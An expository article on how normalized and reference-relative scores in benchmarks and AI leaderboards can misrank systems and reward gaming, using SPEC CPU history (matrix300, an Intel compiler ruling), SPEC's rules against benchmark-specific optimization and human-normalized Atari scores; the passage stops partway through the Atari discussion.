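# Normalized and reference-relative scores in AI leaderboards: how they misrank models and reward gaming

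## How a reference enters a leaderboard score

An AI leaderboard ranks models by their results on a set of tasks. Its aggregation rule turns the many results for each model into a single ranking. The simplest rule averages the raw results. Before averaging, many leaderboards divide each result by a human's score, an older program's running time or a simple forecast's error, or count how often a model beats one fixed rival. The human, program, forecast or rival used for comparison is called the reference. A normalized score is a raw result rescaled, task by task, by one or two reference values.

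On a single task, normalizing a score is as harmless as converting kilometres to miles. But an average of normalized scores over several tasks is affected by the reference's uneven performance, because the reference is strong on some tasks and weak on others. Computer engineers were already arguing about this problem in the 1980s, when they were comparing processors. Leaderboards now use the same arithmetic to rank language models, game-playing agents and forecasting systems, and it affects which improvements are worth a developer's time.

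### Why leaderboards normalize, and how

A plain average needs results in a common unit, and tasks often lack one. The vision benchmark in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses mIoU (the overlap between predicted and true image regions, which cannot exceed 1), PSNR (an image-quality measure in decibels that commonly runs to 20 or 30), and RMSE (a typical size of error, for which lower is better). In a plain average, PSNR would far outweigh mIoU, and larger errors would raise a model's score. *What are the best systems?* (2022) reports that, in a test on synthetic scores, doubling the numbers on one task produced an error of more than 90% in the ranking by averages, although no system's performance had changed.

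The most direct method is to divide by one reference. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) do this in *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. They divide each model's error by that of a "Seasonal Naive" forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. For program speed, the ratio is usually inverted. A speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so higher is better.

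Other leaderboards place each result between two references, as (score − low) / (high − low), so that the low reference maps to 0 and the high one to 1. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, uses this form. So does the human-normalized score for game-playing agents, in which random play supplies the low value and a human player the high one. The low reference is often easy to choose, because the expected score from random guessing can be calculated. The high reference is harder to choose, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out; that paper takes both references from the most extreme scores in repeated random resamples of the data. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, uses the best and worst listed models as its references, giving them 1 and 0. The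 *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales the language model Beam's scores between those of two other models, one whose performance the developers aim to meet or exceed and a stronger one that is their current target.

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, regardless of the margin, usually with ties counted as half. Some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed reference model. Others compare every model with every other model and average over tasks, which gives the mean win rate. Shchur and colleagues publish a mean win rate next to their error ratios, but note that it is insensitive to how much better the winner was and that it changes as new models join the benchmark. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, follows them in reporting both figures. The vision benchmark averages ranks instead, which is nearly equivalent. On a task with M models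 and no ties, the model in place k beats M − k of its M − 1 rivals, so a low average rank corresponds to a high mean win rate.

### The reference as a hidden set of weights

Suppose a leaderboard has n tasks, a model scores x₁ to xₙ on them, and the reference scores r₁ to rₙ. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by n) of the model's ratios to the reference is

(1/n) × (x₁/r₁ + x₂/r₂ + … + xₙ/rₙ).

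The average of ratios is a weighted sum of raw scores. Each raw score xᵢ is multiplied by 1/(n × rᵢ), where rᵢ is the reference's score on the same task. A raw point on a task where the reference scored 5 therefore counts ten times as much as one on a task where it scored 50. Raw points count most on the tasks where the reference is weakest, even if nobody decided that those tasks matter most.

The effect appears with just two models and two tasks, where higher scores are better. Model A scores 10 on the first task and 40 on the second, while model B scores 20 and 25. The table uses the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), and the harmonic mean (n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals).

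| Aggregation rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 50 | 45 | A |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 1.31 | B |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, B as reference | 1.05 | 1.00 | A |
| Harmonic mean of ratios, A as reference | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| Harmonic mean of ratios, B as reference | 0.76 | 1.00 | B |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | 20.0 | 22.4 | B |

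With A as the reference, a raw point on the first task weighs four times as much as a point on the second, because A scored 10 on the first and 40 on the second. B's ten-point lead on the first task therefore outweighs its fifteen-point deficit on the second. With B as the reference, the two weights are almost equal, so A leads because its total is larger. For any reference, whether or not it is one of the models being compared, A leads under the arithmetic mean when the reference's score on the first task is more than two thirds of its score on the second, and B leads when it is less. A rule is reference-dependent if changing only the reference can change the ranking. The geometric mean avoids this problem. It puts B 12% ahead whichever model is the reference, because a common reference divides every model's geometric mean by the same number.

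Raw totals also weight tasks, giving more weight to those that produce larger numbers. Economists faced the same problem with price indexes, which combine prices of goods rather than task scores. *Elementary Indexes* (Diewert, 2021), a chapter on how statistical offices combine prices, shows that a ratio of average prices is a weighted average of price ratios, in which each good's weight is its share of the sum of starting prices. Expensive goods therefore count for more, even if hardly anyone buys them.

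Rescaling between two references also weights the tasks, though a little less visibly. Subtracting the low reference shifts every model's average equally, so it cannot change their order. But each task's raw score also gets a weight of 1/(n × (high − low)), so a task counts heavily when the two references are close together on it. The Beam developers average within categories of benchmarks and then across categories. Within a category, a benchmark on which the two reference models are 2 points apart therefore gets ten times the weight, per raw point, of one on which they are 20 points apart. If the supposedly stronger reference did worse on a benchmark, the weight would be negative, and improvement there would lower the average. As work went on, the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models, which changed the weights each time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore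 restricts direct comparison to averages computed with the same references. It also describes the average as a "hill-climbing target" for the team, so the weights could influence which changes to the model looked worthwhile. There is no sign that the team exploited the weights.

### Which way the bias runs

In the example, each model beats the other when the other is the reference. This reflects a general property of ratios. When B's score is divided by A's on each task, and A's by B's, the product of the arithmetic means of the two sets of ratios is never below 1.

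To prove this, let tᵢ be the ratio b/a on task i. The product of the two means is 1/n² times the sum of tᵢ/tⱼ over all n² combinations of i and j. The n terms with i = j are each 1. The other terms come in pairs, tᵢ/tⱼ and tⱼ/tᵢ, and each pair adds up to at least 2 because a positive number plus its reciprocal is never less than 2. The sum is therefore at least n², so the product is at least 1. It equals 1 only when b/a is the same on every task. In the example, the product is 1.3125 × 1.05, or about 1.38.

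So if A and B tie by the geometric mean, an arithmetic mean of ratios still puts the model that isn't the reference above 1, unless the two models' scores are identical throughout. The harmonic mean favors the reference instead, because multiplying B's score relative to A by A's score relative to B never gives more than 1. With the geometric mean, that product is always exactly 1. Diewert sets out all three results for prices, comparing two months instead of two models. An index built on the arithmetic mean can report inflation over a period even when every price ends where it started. For that reason, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, excludes this formula from the elementary price indexes in its harmonized consumer index.

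Diewert also approximates the gap between the means. If each ratio is expressed as a proportional deviation from the average ratio, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by about half the variance of these deviations, times the average ratio, and the harmonic mean falls below the geometric mean by about the same amount. The gap is therefore small on a leaderboard where every model resembles the reference, and larger where models have sharp strengths and weaknesses relative to it. The arithmetic mean favors the models with the most uneven profiles. Suppose the example also includes a model C, which scores 12 and 48. It beats A by 20% on both tasks and has a raw total of 60 to B's 45. With A as the reference, the arithmetic mean still ranks B first, at 1.31 to C's 1.20, while the geometric mean ranks C first, at 1.20 to B's 1.12.

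The bias favors the challenger when a higher ratio is better, as in averages of score ratios or speed-ups. It favors the reference in averages of time ratios, because the arithmetic mean overstates the challenger's times. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement on computer performance, gives an example in which computer A runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds and computer B runs them in 10 and 100. Normalized to A, B's average time is 5.05, so A looks about five times as fast. Normalized to B, A's average time is 5.05, so B looks faster by the same factor. A harmonic mean of speed-ups also favors the reference, because it is the reciprocal of the arithmetic mean of time ratios.

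Computer B finishes both programs in 110 seconds and A takes 1,001, so someone who has to run each program once should buy B, even though the two computers have the same geometric mean. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, concluded from examples like this that the geometric mean is consistent across references but "consistently wrong", since it does not track the time a machine needs to do the work. He advised combining the raw results first, as total time or as a harmonic mean of rates (work per second), and normalizing afterwards if at all. This is sound advice where the raw results add up to something, as seconds do on a known workload, but it doesn't help a benchmark that has to combine different kinds of measurement, such as decibels and overlaps.

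### Scores with and without a true zero

The ratio of two scores is often meaningless, although everything above assumes otherwise. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes ratio scales, such as length and duration, from interval scales, such as temperature in Celsius, whose zero is set by convention. Twenty metres is twice ten metres in any unit, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and converting both to Fahrenheit changes the ratio. By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if adding a constant to every value would leave it as useful as before.

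Running times and error counts qualify as ratio scales because zero means no time or no errors. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) lists training time and energy consumption among the AI measures with a true zero. He treats a statistical "capability" score as an interval scale at best, and a model's leaderboard position as only ordinal. Points in many games, like degrees Celsius, have an arbitrary zero, since the designer chose where the count starts. Suppose the first task in the example is a game, and a new edition gives every player 100 extra points at the start. A now has 110 and B has 120. Neither plays any better, but B's ratio to A on that task has dropped from 2 to 1.09, and the geometric mean now puts A ahead by 21%, where before it had B ahead by 12%. The ranking by geometric mean can therefore change with an arbitrary zero, even though it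 doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

Rescaling between two references removes the free points, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. But the low reference becomes the new zero, so a statement such as "twice the human score" is true only relative to that choice. Any model that does worse than the low reference gets a negative score, and the geometric mean has no sensible value for a mix of positive and negative scores. Leaderboards that rescale this way therefore tend to use medians or arithmetic means, and arithmetic means bring back the hidden weights.

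Accuracy and error rate both have a true zero, but their geometric means can rank the same models differently. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly has a score only 2% higher than a model at 96%, yet it makes half as many errors. If the first model gets 98% and 40% on two tasks and the second gets 96% and 50%, the second has the higher geometric mean accuracy, but the first has the lower geometric mean error rate.

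Some researchers now check directly whether a scale is a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test whose items get their difficulty from a reference language model. It states that on a ratio scale, abilities measured with different reference models should be proportional, with no offset, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are. A new reference would then change only the unit.

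### Misranking, gaming and what to ask of a rule

A leaderboard misranks models when it places one above another that is better at what the leaderboard's makers set out to measure. If changing the reference reverses the order of two models, the leaderboard must misrank them under one of the two references. This can happen without anyone being at fault. Developers game a leaderboard when they raise a model's rank without a matching gain in the ability being measured. We can show by arithmetic that a trick would raise a model's rank, but we need evidence to establish whether anyone has used it. Many scoring rules have been proven to create an incentive for gaming, although no developer is known to have acted on it.

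The obvious test of a rule is whether its ranking survives a change of reference. A related test, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is whether the order of two models stays the same regardless of which other models are on the board. *NeuCo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for compact numerical summaries of satellite data, documents a failure of this second test that involved no cheating. It occurred during a competition in which the weight of each task depended on how far the teams' results on it varied. One team's new submission shifted the weights by a few percent and swapped the positions of two other teams, although it ranked below both. A deliberately random entry, which the organizers used as a baseline, could inflate the weight of any task on which everyone else did well.

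Under an arithmetic mean of ratios, a single task can control the ranking if its reference score is close to zero. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 before they take the geometric mean, but the ranking is then strictly independent of the baseline only while no ratio reaches those limits. Harmonic means are instead overly sensitive to very low values. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents speed up existing code and the official score is a harmonic mean. For each set of submissions, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines the score.

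Scoring rules also differ in which improvements they reward. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) compares the means on this point. If two programs both start at the reference speed and one becomes ten times as fast, the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups gives this the same credit as making both programs 5.5 times as fast. The equivalent is about 3.2 times for the geometric mean and 1.8 times for the harmonic mean. Under the arithmetic mean, each further doubling of the same program's speed gets more credit than the one before, which rewards developers for continuing to work on a task that is already going well. Under the harmonic mean, each further doubling gets less credit, so developers gain more by improving the slowest program. The geometric mean gives every doubling equal credit, whichever program it occurs in. For forecasts, it also matters whether the rule rewards forecasters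 for reporting what they actually believe.

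## SPEC: the geometric mean of ratios to a reference machine

*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) uses five benchmark programs and three processors, R, M and Z, to show how much the choice of reference matters. The table gives the running times and several ways of combining them. Lower is better in every row.

| | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program E | 417 | 244 | 134 |
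| Program F | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Program H | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| Program I | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| Program K | 772 | 368 | 369 |
| Total time | 40,787 | 34,362 | 66,708 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, R as reference | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, M as reference | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, Z as reference | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, R as reference | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
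| Geometric mean of ratios, M as reference | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The arithmetic mean makes M 1% slower than R when R is the reference, but R 32% slower than M when M is the reference. Each of the three processors ranks first when it is the reference, which is the usual bias in averages of time ratios. M is faster than R on four of the five programs. With R as the reference, those four programs lower the sum of M's ratios by 1.24, but M takes 2.3 times as long as R on program H, which raises the sum by 1.32 and more than cancels the four gains.

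Under the geometric mean, M is 14% below R whichever processor is the reference, and Z is about 1% below M. Fleming and Wallace recommended this average for normalized results. They also proved that it is the only average that meets three conditions they thought a summary of ratios should satisfy.

### Why only the geometric mean qualifies

Let f be a rule that turns a list of n positive ratios into one number. The three conditions are:

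- Reflexive: f(x, x, …, x) = x. A processor that takes twice as long on every program gets a 2.
- Symmetric: listing the programs in a different order does not change the result.
- Multiplicative: f(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) × f(y₁, …, yₙ).

Only the multiplicative condition deals with the reference machine. On any single program, M's time relative to R, multiplied by Z's time relative to M, equals Z's time relative to R, because M's time cancels. Under a multiplicative rule, the same holds for the averages. The arithmetic mean doesn't meet this condition, since the table's figures of 1.01 and 1.32 multiply to about 1.3 instead of 1.

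The proof for three programs with ratios a, b and c uses three rotations of the list: (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b). By symmetry, f has the same value for all three, so the product of the three values is f(a, b, c)³. By the multiplicative condition, this product also equals f of the list formed by multiplying the three lists position by position, which is (abc, abc, abc). By reflexivity, f of that list is abc. So f(a, b, c)³ = abc, and f(a, b, c) is the cube root of abc, the geometric mean. For n programs, the same argument with n rotations gives the nth root of the product.

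Each condition rules out some alternatives. The plain product of the ratios is symmetric and multiplicative but not reflexive, because a processor that takes twice as long on all five programs would score 32. A weighted geometric mean, which counts some programs more than others, is reflexive and multiplicative but not symmetric. The plain product would rank processors in the same order as the geometric mean, so the conditions together require more than a stable ranking. They also fix the size of the gaps, so that "14% less" means the same thing for every reference.

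None of the conditions concerns how long a processor takes to finish anyone's work. In the table, Z has the best geometric mean but takes 66,708 units of time to run the five programs once, nearly twice as long as M.

### Smith's objection and the choice of workload

Smith made this complaint with an example that Fleming and Wallace had printed themselves. It has two programs, weighted by their shares of a workload, and three processors:

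| | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, time | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2, time | 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean of times | | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean of times | | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Y takes the most time on this workload, 36% more than X, yet it ranks fastest by geometric mean. Compared with X, Y halves the time on program 1 and doubles it on program 2. These changes would cancel in a geometric mean with equal weights, but program 1 has the larger weight here, so Y scores better than X. However, the halving saves only 10 units of time, while the doubling adds 40.

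The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "consistently wrong" suggests. Smith acknowledged that Fleming and Wallace also had a rule in favor of averaging raw times, and had used this same example to illustrate it. He objected to their other rule, which applies the geometric mean to normalized results.

Smith thought new hardware made the question urgent. Vector computers, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, ran some programs a hundred or more times as fast as others. Smith imagined two programs, one with a constant speed of 1 and the other speeding up from 1 to 1,000. When the second program reaches 1,000, the arithmetic mean of the speeds is about 500 and the geometric mean about 32, but the harmonic mean is still just below 2. If both programs do the same amount of computation, the harmonic mean correctly reflects the time saved, because even making one of them infinitely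 fast only halves the total time.

All of this depends on knowing the workload. Smith's premise was that the computer has a fixed set of work to do, in known proportions, and that the best computer finishes it first. In the table of five programs, program I takes 97% of R's total time. If a buyer's work has those proportions, Z is a terrible choice. If program I is long only because somebody gave it a large input, the totals mostly measure program I, and the other four programs barely affect them.

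For two computers, the geometric mean can represent a workload with different proportions, but *Choosing the Right Mean* points out that in general no such workload exists for three or more. In Smith's example, a workload that runs program 1 about six times for every run of program 2 would reproduce the geometric mean's 13% advantage for Y over X. On that workload, however, Z would take 63% longer than X, while the geometric mean gives a difference of 15%.

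The argument is still going on. In *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, Eeckhout (2024) called for retiring the geometric mean and proposed a harmonic mean of speed-ups in two versions, equal-time and equal-work. In the equal-time version, we scale the programs so that each takes the same time on the reference machine, say one hour. A program with a speed-up of s then takes 1/s hours on the new machine. The total time for n programs changes from n hours to the sum of the 1/s terms. Dividing n by that sum gives the harmonic mean of the speed-ups, which is therefore the real speed-up for a workload in which the reference machine spends equal time on each program.

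This also explains how the contradictory figures of 1% and 32% can both be correct: they describe different workloads. M needs 1% more time than R for a workload that divides R's time equally among the five programs, which means running program H about 600 times for each run of program I. R needs 32% more time than M for a workload that divides M's time equally, which means running H about 220 times for each run of I. The equal-time version therefore depends on the reference machine, because changing the reference changes the workload. The equal-work version avoids this by fixing the amount of computation in each program, but it requires an agreed measure of computation.

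Nematallah argues that the right average depends on which gains have equal value. If each second saved has the same value in every program, as it does when the programs run one after another, the right average of speeds is harmonic, weighted by the amount of work in each program. If each percentage gain has the same value in every program, the right average is geometric. The arithmetic mean suits measurements that are directly proportional to the absolute quantity of interest. On this view, Smith and Eeckhout both assumed that the programs run one after another, which does not fit a benchmark suite. Nematallah gives the example of a server that takes 503 seconds to run one SPEC program, perlbench, and 113 seconds to run another, x264, which does not make perlbench 4.5 times as important.

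The choice of mean can affect a purchase. Nematallah plots results for more than 9,000 machines and finds that their arithmetic and harmonic means are strongly correlated. But one Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC server's harmonic mean is 19% higher. One of those rankings would mislead a buyer even if nobody had gamed the benchmark.

For a suite like SPEC's, Nematallah has the better argument, because how long each program runs depends on the input the suite's designers chose. But the score doesn't predict how long any particular job will take, so Smith's advice still holds for someone who knows their workload.

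### How SPEC CPU 2026 computes a score

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit organization founded in 1988 whose members include hardware vendors, software vendors and universities. It has used the geometric mean since its first suite, in 1989. That suite's headline score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of ten ratios, each comparing a machine's running time with that of a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer made by DEC (Case, *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, 1992).

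The current edition, SPEC CPU 2026, came out on May 5, 2026. SPEC (2026) considered more than 70 applications and chose 38, from which it made 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the previous edition, SPEC CPU 2017. The benchmarks include compilers, a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a model of the sun's magnetic field. They form four suites of 12 to 14 programs, each with its own scores. Two suites measure how quickly a machine finishes one copy of each program, and the other two measure how much work it gets through when running several copies at once.

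The reference machine is a Lenovo server with an Ampere eMAG processor. In the single-copy suites, the ratio for each program is the reference machine's time divided by the tested machine's time. SPEC gives the example of ntest, which plays the board game Othello. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds and the tested machine took 2,956, so the ratio is 12.70. In the suites that run several copies, the ratio is also multiplied by the number of copies. For a smaller version of ntest, the reference machine ran one copy in 638 seconds and a tested machine ran four copies in 295, so the ratio is 8.65. Testers run the whole suite either three times and take the median for each program, or twice and take the slower result for each. The suite's score is the geometric mean of the ratios.

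SPEC correctly states that the relative performance of any two systems would stay the same if it used a different reference machine, which is the property Fleming and Wallace wanted. This applies to comparisons within one edition, not to the scores themselves. A machine normally gets a lower score in the 2026 edition than in the 2017 one because the new reference machine is faster, and there is no formula for converting between the two. Nematallah calls the reference machine superfluous, since a geometric mean of the raw times would give the same comparisons. The reference machine does provide a convenient unit, though. A ratio of 12.70 is easier to interpret than 2,956 seconds, and a list of ratios makes it easy to see where a machine is unusually strong.

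### Matrix300

An average may still be easy to manipulate through the tasks even if nobody can manipulate it by choosing the reference. The first SPEC suite included matrix300, a program that only multiplied matrices. A textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, reports that the program spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, and that several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed it up. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a good one can rearrange the work so that it runs faster.

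Results from 1991 for an IBM workstation show the effect. With an enhanced compiler, matrix300 ran more than nine times as fast as with the standard one. Nasa7 also gained, but the other eight programs hardly changed. Matrix300 then ran 729.8 times as fast as on the VAX, while the ratios of the other nine programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140.

If one of ten programs becomes nine times as fast and the other nine don't change, the geometric mean rises by about 25%, because it is multiplied by the tenth root of 9. If all ten ratios start out equal, the same change raises the arithmetic mean by 80% and the harmonic mean by 10%. Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean therefore makes this trick much less effective, but still useful. The effect is larger in a smaller suite. In December 1991 SPEC began to report its six floating-point programs (those that mainly calculate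 with decimal fractions) as a separate score, and in a geometric mean of six, making one program nine times as fast raises the score by 44%.

This may not have been cheating. The enhanced compiler used blocking, which divides a large matrix into pieces small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory while the program works on them. Case considered the technique legitimate and useful in many settings, but he thought matrix300 had too much weight, so the SPECmark overstated how much real applications would gain from blocking. The companies' investment and the jump in the score are both documented, and most of the 25% was spurious given what the score was meant to measure.

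Matrix300 was also weak because its input numbers were written into the program. An aggressive compiler could in principle calculate most of the answer in advance, leaving very little work to do during the test. Case describes this as a possibility but gives no example.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites and moved the input data for every program into separate files. It also enlarged the floating-point suite to fourteen programs, so a ninefold gain on one of them would raise the overall score by 17%. Case compared the old and new floating-point scores of several machines. The score for IBM's POWERstation 560 fell 40%, and the score for Sun's SPARCstation 2 fell 17%. Most of the programs in the suite were new, so matrix300 can't account for the whole difference, but the two machines' relative standing depended on which programs SPEC had included. Vendors kept quoting the old scores,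 which were usually higher.

### The Intel compiler ruling

A more recent case involves xalancbmk, a program in SPEC CPU 2017 that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of the program's code and data to perform an optimization with "narrow applicability". SPEC added a note of this ruling to the affected results and kept them in its database for historical reference, but said it would publish no more results that used the optimization.

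ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reported more than 2,500 affected results. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* both reported more than 2,600. Most of the affected results were for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors.

The effect on the total score was modest. TechRadar cites an estimate by Phoronix, a hardware news site, of 9% for the single-copy integer suite and about 4% for the suite with several copies. Each suite has ten programs, so if only xalancbmk gained, a 9% rise in the geometric mean means that it ran about 2.4 times as fast, and a 4% rise means about 1.5 times as fast. A very large gain on one program is therefore easy to overlook in the total. But people compare totals, and 4% is enough to reorder machines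 with close scores.

ServeTheHome found signs of the optimization in the results for individual programs. It compared a server using the affected compiler with one that had newer, faster Intel processors of almost the same design. The newer server used a compiler version without the optimization. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk. The site also noticed that Intel had removed the optimization before SPEC published its notes.

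This is documented gaming, but it is less clear who intended it. SPEC's note describes the compiler's behavior but not Intel's reasons for it. Server makers such as xFusion and HPE submitted the results, and there is no evidence that they knew what the compiler was doing.

### Where a percentage is cheapest

Both cases arise because a given percentage speed-up raises the geometric mean equally, whichever program it comes from. If one of ten programs becomes 10% faster, the score is multiplied by the tenth root of 1.1, a rise of just under 1%. On the server in Nematallah's example, a 10% speed-up saves about 46 seconds on perlbench and about 10 seconds on x264, but the score rises by the same amount. A vendor who wants a higher score should therefore work on whichever program can be made another 10% faster with the least effort.

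The program that is easiest to speed up is often the least representative. A large application spreads its running time over thousands of lines of code, so speeding it up by 10% may take many separate improvements, while matrix300 needed only one improvement to one line. With the geometric mean, the gains in score also don't shrink as the program gets faster. Doubling matrix300's speed again would have raised the SPECmark by another 7%. Nematallah shows that if the score were instead a harmonic mean of ten ratios that started out equal, making one program infinitely fast could raise it by no more than 11%.

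Scoring by total time would remove this incentive, but vendors would then concentrate on the longest program, because every second saved would count equally. In Fleming and Wallace's table, R would save less time by running all of E, F, H and K twice as fast than by cutting 2% from its time on program I. Total time might not have reduced the benefit of the matrix300 trick either. Running one program nine times as fast shortens the whole run by as much as a 25% higher overall speed would if that program takes up about 22% of the original running time, and by more if its share is larger. A narrow optimization can therefore improve a machine's score under either rule, so SPEC has to rely on other defences.

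### SPEC's rules against narrow optimization

One defence limits how far testers can tune the compiler to each program. SPEC publishes base and peak scores. For a base score, testers must use the same compiler and optimization settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, except for settings a program needs to run at all. For a peak score, they may choose settings for each program separately, and may first run a program on training data and use the results to guide the compiler. Peak scores are optional, but every published result must include a base score.

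The base rules would have blocked the IBM workstation's 1991 result, because the tester used special settings for matrix300 and nasa7 that the other programs did not get. They did not prevent the special treatment of xalancbmk, because it was built into the compiler and required no special settings. One of the affected results, for an xFusion server, is a base score, and SPEC's listing shows identical compiler settings for all four of the suite's C++ programs, including xalancbmk.

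For that problem SPEC has a direct ban on what it calls "benchmark specials". In the rules for the 2026 edition, SPEC defines these as performance methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. Two objective tests come first:

- A method is a special if it recognizes a SPEC program by something like its name, if the compiler contains parts of the program or its data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program before compilation.
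- A method is not a special if it speeds up at least one piece of independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with the method switched on and ten with it switched off.

If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC considers a list of less exact indicators, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method would ever occur in other programs. SPEC also keeps the right to review borderline cases.

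The ruling on xalancbmk closely fits the description in the first test. Blocking would probably pass, since it speeds up many programs that work with matrices. The 1.75% test doesn't limit how much more a SPEC program may gain than real-world code, so a method could double the speed of one benchmark, speed up a single outside program by 2% and still qualify. The rules also allow vendors to search for the compiler settings that give the best scores. These are gaps in the written rules, and no one has shown a vendor using the 1.75% test in this way.

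Enforcement depends largely on competitors. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. It requires them to disclose enough for others to reproduce the result, and any member can demand the complete data behind a public claim, which the tester must supply within ten working days. The committee responsible for the benchmarks includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, all of which have good reason to look closely at a rival's unusually high ratio. They can spot one because the ratio for every program is published. Matrix300's ratio of 729.8 stood out in a list where nothing else was much above 140, but someone who read only the SPECmark could not have seen it.

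Retiring a program is the most thorough remedy, because a vendor's work on that program then loses its value. SPEC reserves the right to remove benchmarks, change their inputs or require new tests, and it replaces the whole collection from time to time. Xalancbmk is not in the 2026 edition. SPEC gives only general reasons for leaving out older programs, saying that it could not update some and that others added little information. Programs that returned have new inputs or newer source code. The single-copy integer suite has also grown from ten programs to thirteen, so making one program 2.4 times as fast would now add about 7% to the score instead of 9%. SPEC planned to require 2026 results alongside any new 2017 results after three months, and to stop accepting 2017 results for its website after six months, in early November 2026.

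## Atari and ARC-AGI-3: scores measured against human players

SPEC's geometric mean doesn't suit video games, because game scores have no true zero and can be negative after rescaling. Researchers who test game-playing agents therefore use other averages, all of which depend on the reference, in this case a human player.

Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play dozens of these games by reading the screen and moving a simulated joystick. The games use very different scoring scales. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives ranges of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command, so Chopper Command would dominate a plain average.

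### From game points to a percentage of human

The usual remedy is the human-normalized score, which puts random play at 0 and the human at 1, or 100%:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

The measure became standard after Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2015. Fan describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large number of Atari games. Mnih and colleagues compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

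For Breakout, researchers commonly use reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human player. An agent that scores 400 therefore gets a normalized score of (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,383%. In an arithmetic mean over the usual 57 games, that result adds about 24 percentage points to the average. Going from random play to human level in any other game adds 100/57, or about 1.75 points. This includes Private Eye, where rewards are rare, an agent has to plan far ahead, and the reference scores are 24.9 for random play and 69,571.3 for the human. The Breakout result therefore counts as much as reaching human level in nearly 14 other games.

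The human's scores implicitly weight each game's raw points. The gap between random play and the human's score is 28.8 points in Breakout and about 69,546 in Private Eye, so one raw point in Breakout counts as much as about 2,400 in Private Eye. A developer would raise the mean normalized score more by gaining 3 points in Breakout than by gaining 7,000 in Private Eye.

These weights depend on how well one person happened to play. Had the human scored 60 in Breakout, the same agent would be at 683% and would contribute 12 points to the mean instead of 24. If the human scores below random play, the scale reverses and better agents get lower scores. Bellemare and colleagues reported, as a rough comparison, the average of five attempts by a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. In Boxing, the beginner scored −2 and random play scored −1, so the formula would divide by −1. One of their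 learning agents scored 44, far better than anyone else in the comparison, and would have a human-normalized score of −4,500%. Another scored −3, worse than both the beginner and random play, and would get 200%.

Bellemare and colleagues did not normalize by this beginner's scores. They warned that human scores have their own problems, because people often play without trying to maximize their score and already know things about the world that a program has to learn.

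### Zaxxon

Their own averages, which used a different reference, had problems. They tested five learning agents on 55 games. The agents used the same learning algorithm but encoded the game differently, four from the screen and one from the console's memory. They also ran 37 trivial agents, which played at random, repeated a single action, or repeated it 95% of the time. On each game, the worst score among these 37 counted as 0 and the best as 1.

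In the shooting game Zaxxon, the best trivial agent averaged about 2 points, while the agents LSH and BASS averaged 3,365 and 2,069. Those scores are roughly 1,700 and 1,000 times the gap between the worst and best trivial agents. On a normalized scale where 1 is meant to be a respectable result, Zaxxon alone therefore added about 12 more to LSH's average over 55 games than to BASS's.

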